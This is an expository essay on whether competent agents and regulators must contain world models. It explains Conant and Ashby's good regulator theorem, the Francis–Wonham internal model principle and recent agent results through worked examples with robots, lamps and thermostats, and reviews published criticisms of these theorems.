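# Must competent agents and regulators model their environments? The formal results and what they show

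## What would a proof that competent agents must model their world have to show?

A world model is, loosely, whatever lets a system anticipate how its surroundings will behave. Examples include a map in a driver's head, a weather simulation, and the part of a chess program that works out which positions can come next. Hardly anyone disputes that such a model can help, but a small group of theorems concludes that any system that controls its surroundings, or acts in them, well enough must in some sense contain a model of them. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) presented the oldest of these, the good regulator theorem of cybernetics. Bruce Francis and W. M. Wonham followed in 1976 with the internal model principle of control theory. Since 2024, AI researchers have proved further results about agents that adapt to changed conditions or pursue many goals.

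The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), arguing that complete internal models of the surroundings are impossible to obtain and "not at all necessary for agents to act in a competent manner". Early mobile robots such as Shakey built a model of the room, planned a path through it and only then moved, all very slowly. Brooks's robots kept consulting their sensors instead, on the principle that "the world is its own best model". One of them, Herbert, wandered around looking for soda cans and carried them back to where it had started, with no map and no memory reaching back more than three seconds. It retraced its path by rules such as turning left after going south through a door, with one set of rules for when its hand was empty and another for when it held a can. Brooks did accept partial models that serve a particular task, and a later robot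 in his laboratory built and used a map of landmarks. He claimed that intelligence needs no central model for the rest of the system to consult, and he expected this to hold for human intelligence too.

Conant and Ashby thought their theorem changed model-making "from optional to compulsory", for brains as well as machines. If the theorem is valid, a working robot such as Herbert cannot refute it. Herbert either falls outside the theorem's assumptions or contains a model in the theorem's sense, and we need exact definitions of the theorem's terms to tell which.

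### A robot, three rooms and three doors

Take a delivery robot that works in an office, a store and a lab, with a door between each pair of rooms. On each attempt, the door between the office and the store opens with probability 0.9, the door between the store and the lab with probability 0.8, and the door between the office and the lab with probability 0.4. If a door sticks, the robot stays where it is and uses up one step.

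The agent is the robot's control program. The environment is everything outside the agent that affects it or is affected by it, including the doors and the position of the robot's own body. Since the doors behave the same way at every attempt, the environment's state is just the room the robot is in. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed, and its goal if it has one, to an action or to probabilities of actions.

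The environment has transition probabilities: how likely each next state is, given the present state and the action. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as an approximation of these probabilities with a bounded error. If P(s′ | s, a) is the true probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and P̂ is the estimate, then

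|P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε

for every s, a and s′. For the robot, that means a table of how often each door opens, correct to within ε. Merely knowing which room it is in would not count, because a record of the present state does not predict what an action will do.

A proof also needs a measure of competence, such as regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best achievable performance. Suppose the robot is in the office and must reach the lab within two steps. Trying the direct door twice succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Trying the store door first, and then the door to the lab from whichever room the robot is in, succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76, and no policy does better. A robot that only tries the direct door therefore has an absolute regret of 0.12 and a relative regret of 0.12/0.76, or about 16 per cent. When there are many goals,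 one must also specify whether the bound on regret applies to every goal or only to the average. A robot that handles nine errands perfectly and always fails the tenth has an average relative regret of 0.1 and a worst-case relative regret of 1.

A regulator, or controller, is a system that acts to keep some outcome constant or within a target set. The same control program is a regulator if the office has a charger and the program must keep the battery from running flat. Control engineers call the system under control the plant, and distinguish it from the controller and from outside disturbances.

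### Why known results on optimal control do not settle the matter

Given an accurate table of the doors and enough computing time, the robot can work out the best plan for any errand. In this sense, a model is sufficient for acting well. Necessity is the converse claim that an agent must have a model to act well. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, asks whether an internal model is necessary for good regulation. Control theory has results in both directions. The sufficiency results show engineers how to build controllers, while Bin, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, reserve the name "internal model principle" for the necessity results.

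In the theory of optimal decisions, the sufficiency results came first. They cover partial observability, where an agent's observations do not fully reveal the environment's state. For example, the robot might start in the office and try the store door without noticing whether it got through. A careful reasoner would then give probability 0.9 to the store and 0.1 to the office. These probabilities form a belief state, which Bayes's rule revises with every new observation. Edward Sondik in 1971, and Leslie Kaelbling and colleagues in 1998, worked out how to control a system from its belief state. An agent that knows the belief state can forget the rest of its history and still act optimally. But as Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, these results are constructive. They show that an optimal controller can work from beliefs but leave open whether it has to.

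On the two-step errand, the robot can reach the optimum of 0.76 in the dark without holding any probabilities. It can follow a two-line script, "try the store door; then try the door to the lab". The second line is right whichever room the robot has ended up in.

Still, something about the doors follows from the fact that the script is optimal. Write x for the opening probability of the door between office and store, y for store and lab, and z for office and lab. The script does at least as well as two tries at the direct door exactly when

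xy + (1 − x)z ≥ 1 − (1 − z)²,

which simplifies to x(y − z) ≥ z(1 − z). One inequality in three unknowns is not much, and a great many buildings satisfy it. A robot that also chose correctly on many other errands would satisfy many such inequalities at once, and together they might leave only a narrow range for each door. Whether they do depends on the errands. If the goal is to be in the lab on the very next step, the best move from the office is to try the direct door, whether it opens nine times in ten or once in a hundred, so the right choice carries no information about how well the door works. Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this exception, for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes.

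### The common form of the theorems

The theorems all assume that a system meets some standard of competence, and they make further assumptions about the environment and how the system connects to it. They conclude that the system has a model, and each theorem must define what counts as a model. Nayebi calls such results selection theorems. They show that any system that performs well enough on some class of tasks must have a certain internal structure, however it came to perform well.

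The standards of competence differ considerably. Conant and Ashby ask that the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of their scatter, be as low as possible. Wonham asks for a tracking error of exactly zero. Richens and colleagues bound the relative regret on every goal in a large class. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, set the most permissive standard, asking only that there be some set of starting conditions from which agent and environment together stay within a target set forever. Even a doorstop meets this standard, so the model may contain almost nothing.

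A theorem of this form applies only to systems that meet its standard, and systems that miss it may or may not have a model. It also matters that the standard is success in the actual environment. Since Leonard Savage's work, decision theorists have had representation theorems, which show that an agent with sufficiently orderly preferences behaves as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues object that it may be possible to fit beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts purely at random. A robot that picks doors by coin toss has learned nothing about the doors, whatever beliefs an analyst fits to it. So a proof that competence requires a model of the world has to tie the model to how the world behaves, which orderly preferences alone do not do.

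### Four meanings of "model"

The proof would also have to define "model". Conant and Ashby start from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, which everyone would call a model, and move by small steps to a relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated heights and a subway map that shows only the connections. They find no natural boundary between models and other things. They admit it might seem that one could assert practically anything about models and then "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions". That worry is fair, and the theorems use four different definitions of the word.

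The oldest notion of a model is a map between the states of two systems. For example, a robot might circle four rooms in a fixed order, moving once a minute, while a lamp switches between on and off every minute. The map sends the first and third rooms to "on" and the other two to "off". If the lamp starts in the state assigned to the robot's room, the two will keep matching, because moving the robot and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then switching the lamp. A map that preserves structure in this way is called a homomorphism, and it may merge distinct states. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, build their formal definition of a model on this idea. They stress that the map belongs to an outside theorist's description of the two systems. The lamp in the example has no access to the robot.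 Conant and Ashby's theorem establishes a looser relation, a mapping from states of the regulated system to actions of the regulator.

Control engineers usually use "model" to mean a mechanism that reproduces a signal. Suppose the temperature in the lab swings with the time of day, and a heating controller that measures only its own error cancels the swing perfectly. The error is then zero, so the controller's input carries no information about what to do next. The heating must still rise and fall with a period of twenty-four hours, so something in the controller has to oscillate with that period on its own. It reproduces the behaviour of the signal generator, the dynamical system that engineers imagine as the source of the disturbance, but it need not reproduce anything else about the building. In the linear setting, Bin and colleagues describe a controller that contains a replica of the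 generator's dynamics, driven by the error. In Wonham's more abstract version, which uses only sets and functions, the conclusion is again a map between states, but one that keeps every state of the generator distinct.

The recent theorems on agents mostly concern information recoverable from the policy, meaning information that can be computed from the agent's choices alone. The inequality about the doors was a small first example. Richens and colleagues give an algorithm that presents a competent agent with a series of either-or goals and calculates approximate transition probabilities from its choices. The agent need not store this information as a table, and Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem does not show that the agent uses it to plan. Richens and Tom Everitt had proved a related theorem in 2024 about causal models. A causal model is a graph of causes, with probabilities,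 that can be used to compute the effect of any outside change to a variable.

Finally, Virgo and colleagues treat a model as a consistent attribution of beliefs to a system by an observer. Suppose the robot's whole memory is one bit, which is 0 when the robot detects the office's radio beacon and 1 when it does not. An observer can interpret 0 as the belief that the robot is in the office, and 1 as the belief that it is in the store or the lab. The attribution is consistent if, after any action and sensor reading, the new belief allows every room that is still possible given the old belief, the action and the reading. Another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same bit, and Virgo and colleagues accept that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system. The doorstop has only one state, so an observer can attribute only one belief to it, which never changes.

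These definitions are partly related. Baltieri and colleagues prove that when one system models another through a state map, and neither takes outside input, an observer can also interpret the modelling system as a Bayesian reasoner whose beliefs never depend on what it observes. A central map of the kind Brooks rejected could satisfy several of the definitions, but none requires one.

| Theorem | Sense of "model" it delivers |
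|---|---|
| Good regulator theorem, Conant and Ashby, 1970 | Map between states |
| Internal model principle, Francis and Wonham, 1976 | Mechanism that reproduces a signal |
| Abstract internal model principle, Wonham, 2018 | Map between states |
| Adaptation to changed conditions, Richens and Everitt, 2024 | Causal model recoverable from the policy |
| Pursuit of many goals, Richens and colleagues, 2025 | World model recoverable from the policy |
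| Good regulator theorem for embodied agents, Virgo and colleagues, 2025 | Consistent attribution by an observer |
| Selection theorems for average regret, Nayebi, 2026 | World model recoverable from the policy; under partial observability, distinctions the agent's memory must keep |

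## What does the good regulator theorem prove?

Conant and Ashby's theorem concerns a single interaction between a regulator and the rest of the world. The world is in some state s, the regulator takes an action r, and s and r together determine an outcome z. In one of their examples, a hunter fires at a pheasant flying past. The bird's angle, the wind and the light differ from shot to shot, and the hunter's brain has to respond to them. The outcome is a hit or a miss.

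A staircase lamp is a smaller example that is easier to calculate with. It has one switch at the bottom and one at the top, and it lights up when the two switches are in different positions. People at the bottom flip their switch as they please. A regulator at the top can see the bottom switch and must use the top one to keep the lamp steady. Let s be the position of the bottom switch and r the position of the top switch, each 0 or 1, and let z be 0 when the lamp is dark and 1 when it is lit. Then z = (r + s) mod 2, which is 0 if r and s are equal and 1 if they differ.

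The general setup has a set S of states, a set R of actions and a set Z of outcomes. Each state s has a fixed probability p(s), and a table ψ gives the outcome ψ(r, s) of taking action r in state s. The regulator is a policy p(r | s), the probability of each action in each state. Since p(s) and ψ are fixed, the choice of policy determines how often each outcome occurs.

### Success as low entropy

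Conant and Ashby first define good regulation as keeping the outcome within a set G of good outcomes, such as hits. For the theorem they switch to a different standard, the entropy, or scatter, of the outcomes:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. If the lamp is always dark, or always lit, the entropy is 0. If it is lit half the time, the entropy is 1 bit, the most that two outcomes allow, and if it is lit one time in ten the entropy is about 0.47 bits. An optimal regulator is one whose entropy no other policy can beat.

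Conant and Ashby prefer entropy because it also works for outcomes that one can only classify, such as the species of fish that a trawler catches. But entropy depends only on probabilities, so replacing a good outcome with a bad one of the same probability leaves it unchanged.

### The proof

Take an optimal regulator, and suppose that in some state s it sometimes takes action r₁, which leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes action r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂. Let p₁ and p₂ be the overall probabilities of these outcomes, counting all states, and label them so that p₁ is at least as large as p₂. Now let the regulator take r₁ a little more often in state s, and r₂ a little less, so that an amount of probability Δ moves from z₂ to z₁. The entropy then changes at the rate

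dH/dΔ = log₂ [(p₂ − Δ) / (p₁ + Δ)].

The fraction is below 1 for every positive Δ, so the logarithm is negative and the entropy falls. But the regulator was optimal, so no change of policy can lower the entropy. The supposition was therefore false, and in any given state, all the actions an optimal regulator ever takes lead to the same outcome.

On the staircase, suppose the bottom switch is in each position half the time, and the regulator copies it when it is at 0 but tosses a coin when it is at 1. The lamp is then dark three quarters of the time, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. If the regulator instead copies the switch three out of every four times it is at 1, the lamp is dark seven eighths of the time and the entropy drops to 0.54 bits. If it always copies the switch, the lamp stays dark and the entropy is 0.

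An optimal regulator may still choose at random between several actions in the same state, as long as they all lead to the same outcome. The last step of the proof is to keep one of these actions for each state and drop the others. This does not change the outcomes, so it does not change their entropy. Conant and Ashby call the result the simplest optimal regulator, and their theorem is that its actions are a function h of the system's states.

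They simplify the proof by assuming that all optimal regulators produce the same outcome probabilities. This assumption is false for the staircase, because a lamp that is always lit is as steady as one that is always dark, but the argument above does not depend on it.

### When the best regulator ignores the system

Now suppose the wire to the bottom switch has broken, so that the lamp depends on the top switch alone: z = r. There are four functions from the bottom switch's position to the top switch's position. With the bottom switch in each position half the time, they give these entropies, in bits:

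| Rule for the top switch | Bottom switch works | Wire broken |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy the bottom switch | 0 | 1 |
| Do the opposite of the bottom switch | 0 | 1 |

While the bottom switch works, the regulator has to track it, so anyone who knows the rule can tell the bottom switch's position from the top one's. If the wire is broken, the regulator must do the same thing whatever the bottom switch does, and tracking it would make the lamp flicker as much as a coin toss would. The theorem holds in both cases, because a constant function such as "always 0" is still a function of s.

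Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h". By that definition, the top switch stuck at 0 is a model of a bottom switch that people flip all day. Richens and colleagues make the same objection in general terms. A deterministic policy could assign the same action to every state, so they do not accept one as meaningful evidence that an agent has a model of its environment. All four rules in the table are functions, including the ones that regulate worst, so having a "model" in this sense does not distinguish good regulators from bad ones.

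The table ψ determines what an action will lead to, much as the transition probabilities did for the delivery robot. A planner would want to know ψ more than any other part of the situation, but the proof also does not imply that the regulator contains it. The regulator only has to apply the right rule, which someone who knows ψ may have worked out in advance, or which a long process of trial and error may have produced.

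### From a mapping to an isomorphism

Conant and Ashby make a much stronger claim in their paper's abstract, that a regulator as successful and simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". An isomorphism normally pairs the elements of two structures one to one and preserves the relations between them. The broken wire is a counterexample because the bottom switch has two states and the simplest optimal regulator has only one action. There are also no relations for h to preserve, since the states have probabilities but no laws governing how one state follows another.

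In the body of the paper, Conant and Ashby use "isomorphism" more loosely. An input i reaches both the system, which responds with σ(i), and the regulator, which responds with ρ(i). They count the relationship between these responses as a type of isomorphism if ρ(i) = h[σ(i)] for some mapping h. A constant h also meets this condition.

In some cases, a perfect regulator must distinguish every state. Suppose that perfect regulation is possible, so the regulator can produce the same outcome in every state, and that no single action gives the same outcome in two different states. Then a perfect regulator cannot use one action for two states, because the outcomes would differ. So h must be one to one, and the actions carry complete information about the state. The staircase with a working bottom switch meets both conditions. But these are conditions on the table ψ, and Conant and Ashby's theorem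 does not include them.

### Which regulators the theorem covers

The word "every" in the title is wrong, as Conant and Ashby concede in their first comment on the theorem. They write that "not all optimal regulators are models of their regulands" (the reguland is the system under regulation), and add that the exceptions are all unnecessarily complex. Suppose, for example, that the regulator can press its switch with either of two fingers. It could copy the bottom switch faultlessly and choose the finger by tossing a coin. The lamp would stay dark and the entropy would be 0, but the action, which includes the choice of finger, would no longer be a function of s. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the paper does not strictly succeed "even in its own terms". Richens and colleagues' summary, that an agent which minimises entropy must have a deterministic policy, also slightly overstates the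 result, because such an agent can always switch to a deterministic policy without raising the entropy but need not have one.

"Simple" is also weaker here than it sounds, because the proof removes randomness from the regulator but not pointless distinctions. A regulator that used one finger whenever the bottom switch was at 0 and the other whenever it was at 1 would count as simple, although the choice of finger makes no difference to the lamp.

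### A regulator that already sees the state

John Wentworth, who writes on the theory of agents, gave the best-known criticism in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). He called the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. People usually take modeling a system to mean reconstructing its variables or structure from some information about them, and he considers the paper's claim false in that sense.

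Conant and Ashby introduce a source of disturbances, such as snow at an airport, that affects both the system and the regulator. In the proof, however, the regulator's policy is p(r | s), so it receives the system's state itself. In one of his objections, Wentworth points out that this is a different problem and that Conant and Ashby do not mention the change. The change makes modelling trivial, because a regulator that merely repeats its input, such as the rule "copy the bottom switch", counts as a model of a system of any complexity.

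He also offers a more charitable reading, which he thinks is what Conant and Ashby intended. Suppose the regulator at the top of the stairs receives only a camera picture, from which the position of the bottom switch, s, can always be worked out. The proof still holds. An optimal regulator without unnecessary variation has to respond in the same way to all pictures with the switch at 1, whatever the light and whoever is standing next to the switch. It behaves like a regulator that works out s from the picture and acts on s alone. This conclusion is more interesting, but it is only about behaviour. A regulator that looked up the action for each picture in a long list would behave identically without working out s. Wentworth went on to prove a version in which the regulator does have to store information about the system.

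A room thermostat fits neither reading. It measures the temperature, which is the outcome, and has no sensor for the weather or an open window. In the discussion under Alfred Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), Richard Kennaway argued that the theorem therefore does not apply to thermostats, or to any controller that senses the variable it controls. Harwood replied that one can divide time into steps and join up many copies of the one-round diagram. One answer was that the controller at each step would still respond to the previous outcome, not to the state. That seems right for the theorem as Conant and Ashby proved it, since the lowest possible entropy may require information that such a controller never gets. Conant and Ashby themselves believed that their account of regulation covered error-driven controllers, although they considered them inferior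 and incapable of perfect regulation.

### Steady but bad outcomes

Entropy doesn't measure whether outcomes are good, so a regulator can be optimal by the theorem's definition and still be useless. Harwood repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F.

The standard can even favour the worse of two available policies. For example, a heating system might be able to bring an office to 20 degrees on nine days out of ten, but only to 12 on the tenth day, when the weather is very cold. If it heats the office as close to 20 degrees as it can each day, the entropy of the temperature is 0.47 bits. If it holds the office at 12 degrees every day, the entropy is 0, so Conant and Ashby's definition counts this policy as the successful one.

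Conant and Ashby state that they define successful regulation as minimal entropy, and note that different measures of success tend to agree when outcomes lie on a numerical scale. The theorem would also change little if they went back to defining success by the set G of good outcomes. The regulator can make good outcomes as likely as possible by taking, in each state, an action that leads to G if there is one, and this again gives a function from states to actions. The weakness lies more in what they conclude from the function than in how they measure success.

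### No memory and no learning

In the abstract, Conant and Ashby also infer from the theorem that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment. But the theorem describes a single round without learning. It compares finished policies, so a regulator that had the right function from the start satisfies it as well as one that learned the function from experience. Conant and Ashby say that their framework can include memory if its sets are defined suitably, for example by letting a state include earlier events. This does not show that a regulator must remember anything, because the proof would then give it the whole history as input.

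Conant and Ashby come closest to discussing learning in their last comment. The best function h can depend on how often the states occur. Suppose that state 1 allows outcome A or outcome B, state 2 forces A, and state 3 forces B. In state 1, the best action produces A if state 2 is more common than state 3, and B if state 3 is more common. If the frequencies drift slowly, the best h changes with them, and Conant and Ashby conclude that a changing system needs a changing model. So h can reflect a little more about the world than its present state. They do not address how a regulator would find out that the frequencies had changed.

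### What can be said for the paper

The mathematician John Baez wrote in a 2016 blog post that he got stuck reading the paper because it uses basic notation in non-standard ways and does not state its hypotheses and conclusion clearly. He worked out his own version of what he took to be its core. Harwood, who set out to explain the proof to beginners, agreed with a surprised reader that the theorem has nothing to do with modelling, and said the mysticism around it made this hard to see.

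Still, the theorem as Conant and Ashby formally state it is correct. They include most of the qualifications in the body of the paper, and they warn in the introduction that the title needs them. Their second comment describes a modest practical use: someone looking for the best regulator needs to search only among functions from states to actions. On the staircase, that means four rules instead of infinitely many mixtures of them. They also asked a good question, whether regulation requires a model or merely benefits from one, at a time when engineers treated models as optional aids. Virgo and colleagues criticize the proof severely, but they think that a similar intuition is right if one defines a model differently.

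Conant and Ashby's claim about the brain is harder to defend. They hoped for a "theoretical neurology" that would specify what a brain has to do, just as hydraulic engineers know what a heart has to do and can measure how efficiently it pumps. They then declared that "there can no longer be question about whether the brain models its environment". A brain meets the theorem's conditions if it receives the full state of its surroundings, achieves exactly the minimum entropy of outcomes, and never acts at random without need. The theorem then implies that the brain responds to each state in a fixed way, which a reflex also does. The theorem doesn't cover brains that perform well but fall short of the minimum, because the proof relies on reaching it exactly.

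### How the title became the theorem

By late 2024 the paper had more than 1,700 citations. Virgo and colleagues trace its influence into control theory and into work on the free energy principle, which holds that living things perceive and act to keep a measure of surprise low. Ruffini (2026), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, says the idea underpins theories of the brain as a predictor, but adds that the theorem holds only in limited settings and that its proof does not clearly establish the main claim. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) calls the spirit of the original paper inspirational but its premises very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

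Other authors accept the title's claim without qualification. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) presents the abstract's sentence about isomorphism as something Conant and Ashby proved, although the broken wire is a counterexample. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) cites the title as the classical statement that world models are necessary, alongside recent theorems about agents that learn transition probabilities, but Conant and Ashby's set-up has no transitions. A commenter on Harwood's explanation worries that many authors have relied on the title without checking whether the proof supports it.

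Conant and Ashby wrote that a good regulator must *be* a model, but some later authors write that it must *contain* one, which suggests an inner part that the rest of the system uses. *TEVSER*, a theory of how living systems represent themselves, starts from the second wording. It assigns each regulator in an organism a model of the subsystem it regulates, and defines the organism's self-representation as the set of all these models. The theorem justifies this step only if a constant response counts as a model.

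*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) reports that people now also use the theorem to argue that machines could be conscious. According to this argument, an effective regulator must contain an internal model, and containing a model is enough for some form of cognition or experience. The paper rejects the argument because a necessary condition for regulation is not a sufficient condition for consciousness. But it grants "entirely" that regulation requires internal models, and it uses the thermostat as an example of a system that contains one.

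## Why must a controller that cancels a persistent disturbance contain its generator?

The internal model principle covers controllers that Conant and Ashby's proof leaves out, such as room thermostats, which work by feedback. Such a controller measures the outcome and acts on the error, the difference between the outcome and its target, and its action changes what it measures next. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (1975) and a better-known 1976 paper, Francis and Wonham gave conditions under which a feedback controller must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance. Astolfi, Praly and Marconi (2019) credit the 1976 paper, together with work by Francis alone and by Davison, with the first proof that the copy is necessary. The theorem is about linear systems, where the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each.

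### A room with a constant source of heat

Let x be the temperature of a lab, in degrees above its target, and suppose it changes according to

x′ = −x + u + d,

where x′ is the rate of change per hour. The term −x is there because a room that is too warm loses heat. The controller chooses u, the heating (or cooling, if u is negative), and d is a disturbance such as the heat from equipment. Since the target is x = 0, x is also the error. The steady error is whatever error remains once the effects of the starting conditions have died away. Without any control, a constant disturbance d = 1 leaves a steady error of 1 degree.

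Proportional control cools in proportion to the error, for example u = −9x. The temperature stops changing when 0 = −x − 9x + 1, so the steady error is 0.1. It cannot be zero, because with no error there would be no cooling. A higher gain, as in u = −99x, would reduce the error to 0.01, but a high gain makes many plants unstable. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) gives the example of a plant that behaves like three such rooms in a chain. Gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave steady errors of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17, and at a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable, so proportional control cannot get this plant's steady error below about 0.11.

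Operators of early controllers dealt with the leftover error by adding a constant to the command and adjusting it by hand. Integral control makes this adjustment automatically. The controller keeps a running total p of the error and cools in proportion to the total:

p′ = x, u = −9p.

If the room and the controller settle, p has stopped changing, so x must be 0. The total has then reached 1/9, and the controller removes exactly the one unit of heat that the equipment adds. Åström and Murray point out that this argument requires only that the system settles, not that the plant is linear. They also cite a survey of more than eleven thousand industrial controllers, 97 per cent of which used the standard combination of proportional, integral and derivative terms.

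The system settles if it is stable. With d = 0, the two equations combine into p″ + p′ + 9p = 0. A motion of the form e^{st} satisfies this if s² + s + 9 = 0, so s = −0.5 ± 2.96i. Engineers call these values of s the poles of the system. The real part, −0.5, makes the motion shrink like e^{−t/2}, and the imaginary part makes it oscillate as it shrinks. A system is stable if all its poles have negative real parts. The integrator on its own has a single pole at 0, since its total stays constant when it receives no input.

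### A disturbance that oscillates

Now suppose the equipment runs in cycles, so that d = sin t. The signal generator for this disturbance is the pair of equations w₁′ = w₂ and w₂′ = −w₁, with d = w₁. *Output regulation and internal model principle*, a chapter of lecture notes from the Swedish university KTH, explains that such a generator fixes the frequency, while the starting state determines the amplitude and phase. For constant disturbances, the generator is w′ = 0.

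The integrator does badly here. It leaves an error that swings with an amplitude of about 0.12, slightly worse than the 0.10 that proportional control leaves. A resonator does better. It has a second internal variable q and a frequency setting ω:

p′ = x − ω²q, q′ = p, u = −9p.

With ω = 0 this is the integrator again. With any other setting, and no error coming in, p and q oscillate by themselves at frequency ω. Against d = sin t, the amplitude of the steady error is

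|ω² − 1| / √((ω² − 1)² + (ω² + 8)²),

which is zero only if ω² = 1, the generator's own value.

| Controller | Steady error, d = 1 | Amplitude of steady error, d = sin t |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.71 |
| Proportional, gain 9 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Integrator, gain 9 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Resonator, ω² = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Resonator, ω² = 1.21 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Integrator and resonator (ω² = 1) together | 0 | 0 |

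The resonator does nothing against a constant disturbance, so equipment that gives off steady heat as well as cycling heat requires both devices. The mistuned resonator, whose frequency is 10 per cent too high, leaves a small error that never goes away. *Approximate robust output regulation of boundary control systems* (2017) notes that a controller's internal model has to be exact and therefore tolerates only very specific changes.

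A copy of the generator is not enough. If the resonator outputs −9q instead of −9p, the poles of the whole system become the roots of s³ + s² + s + 10 = 0. Two of them have a real part of about 0.68, so the error roughly doubles every hour.

### What the controller must do when the error is zero

The table compares only a few designs, but the successful ones match the generator for a general reason. Suppose the error x stays at 0. Then x′ is also 0, so the plant's equation requires u = −d. The controller must therefore keep producing −1 if the disturbance is 1, or −sin t if it is sin t. Its only input, the error, is now zero, so it has to generate that signal from its own dynamics.

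A linear controller whose poles all have negative real parts cannot keep cancelling a persistent disturbance once the error reaches zero, because its output fades when its input stops. A controller needs a pole at 0, like the integrator, to keep producing a constant, and poles at ±i, like the tuned resonator, to keep producing sin t. Bin and colleagues express this requirement as two conditions on the controller when its error input is zero. Its internal state must evolve in step with the generator's state, and its output must equal the signal that keeps the error at zero.

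The controller's copy of the generator specifies the law the disturbance follows but not its size. If the heat from the equipment doubles from 1 to 2, an error reappears, drives the integrator's total from 1/9 to 2/9, and then vanishes. So the designer has to build in the fact that the disturbance is constant, but the controller adjusts to its size by summing the error.

The argument depends on the error being exactly zero. An engineer who can tolerate an error of 0.01 can use u = −99x in this room, without a copy of the disturbance's generator. Bin and colleagues note more generally that error feedback without an internal model can reduce the error, but only at high gain. The theorem therefore applies to perfect control in the long run and does not establish that good control in the everyday sense requires a model.

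### Why robustness matters

The argument also assumed that the error is the controller's only input. Suppose instead that a sensor measures the heat from the equipment, and the controller applies u = −d. The plant's equation becomes x′ = −x, and the error dies away whatever form d takes. This controller has no internal state, so it cannot contain a generator. The KTH notes call this kind of problem "full information" regulation. The equations for solving it include the generator's dynamics, which the notes cite as a sign that a solution generally needs a model of the generator. For this room, however, the equations give u = −d for every generator. Where the generator does affect the solution, it may do so only through constants that the designer calculates in advance.

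The controller u = −d leaves an error when the plant differs slightly from what the designer expected. If the actuator, the device that carries out the controller's commands, is 10 per cent too strong and d = 1, the room obeys x′ = −x − 1.1 + 1 and settles 0.1 degrees below its target. The controller cannot correct this error because it does not measure the temperature. With the same actuator, the integrator's total settles at 1/9.9 instead of 1/9, which brings the room to its target without any retuning.

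Robustness here means that the error still goes to zero after any sufficiently small change in the plant's parameters. Wonham separates the principle into two assertions. The first is that a controller that uses error feedback and regulates perfectly has an internal model. The second is that a controller that regulates perfectly and robustly has both error feedback and an internal model. The second is stronger because it derives the feedback instead of assuming it, and so rules out the control law u = −d.

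Robustness also determines where the copy must be. Suppose a controller sets a cart's speed, so that its position y obeys y′ = u, and steers it to a fixed position r with u = 9(r − y). The cart reaches r exactly even though the controller has no integrator, because the plant contains one (position is the running total of speed). But if a slight slope or spring pulls the cart back, so that y′ = −0.1y + u, it stops about 1 per cent short. González and Antsaklis (1989) describe the general pattern in *Internal Models in Regulation, Stabilization, and Tracking*. When robustness is required, the internal model usually appears in the controller. Otherwise, it belongs to the plant and controller together, and the designer can use whatever the plant already contains.

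### The theorem and a short proof

For linear systems, the principle assumes that a linear generator produces the disturbances and targets, that the generator's motions do not die away, and that the controller stabilises the plant. If the steady error is zero for every starting state, and remains zero under all small changes in the plant, then the controller uses feedback of the regulated variables and contains "a suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure of the exogenous signals" (Francis and Wonham, 1975, quoted by Bin and colleagues). Exogenous signals are the disturbances and targets, and "reduplicated" means that the controller may need several copies of the model.

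The proof for a system with one input and one output takes a few lines. A component's transfer function is the factor by which the component multiplies an input of the form e^{st}. It is P = 1/(s + 1) for the room, C = −9/s for the integral controller, and θ = 1/s for the generator of constants. The poles of a transfer function are the values of s at which it becomes infinite. We call a pole persistent if its real part is zero or positive.

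In the closed loop, a change of target reaches the error multiplied by F = 1/(1 − PC), and a disturbance like d reaches it multiplied by FP. For the error to die away in both cases, neither θF nor θFP may have a persistent pole. But F(1 − PC) = 1 by definition, and multiplying both sides by θ gives

θ = θF − θFP · C.

The left-hand side has the generator's persistent pole. On the right, θF and θFP do not have it, so it has to come from C.

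Laakkonen (2017), in *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems*, proves the version for multiple inputs and outputs by a similar argument. His proof needs to consider only targets, not disturbances, because robustness to changes in the plant already forces the condition on θFP. The cart meets the condition on θF but fails the one on θFP, because the persistent pole there comes from the plant. Laakkonen's condition is also sufficient, so a stabilising controller that meets it regulates robustly.

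He adds that the condition may be stronger than necessary when there are only disturbances to reject and no targets to follow. For example, if a weight hangs on a spring with some friction, a constant push moves it to a new position, but its velocity returns to zero without any controller, however heavy the weight or stiff the spring. If velocity is the regulated variable, the plant rejects constant disturbances by itself.

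### How many copies

Suppose two rooms have separate heaters, and a controller must raise both temperatures by the same amount. If the heaters are identical and never change, a single integrator can drive both with the same command. If one heater weakens, it needs a larger command than the other. Two integrators can provide these different commands, but a single integrator whose output is split in a fixed ratio cannot.

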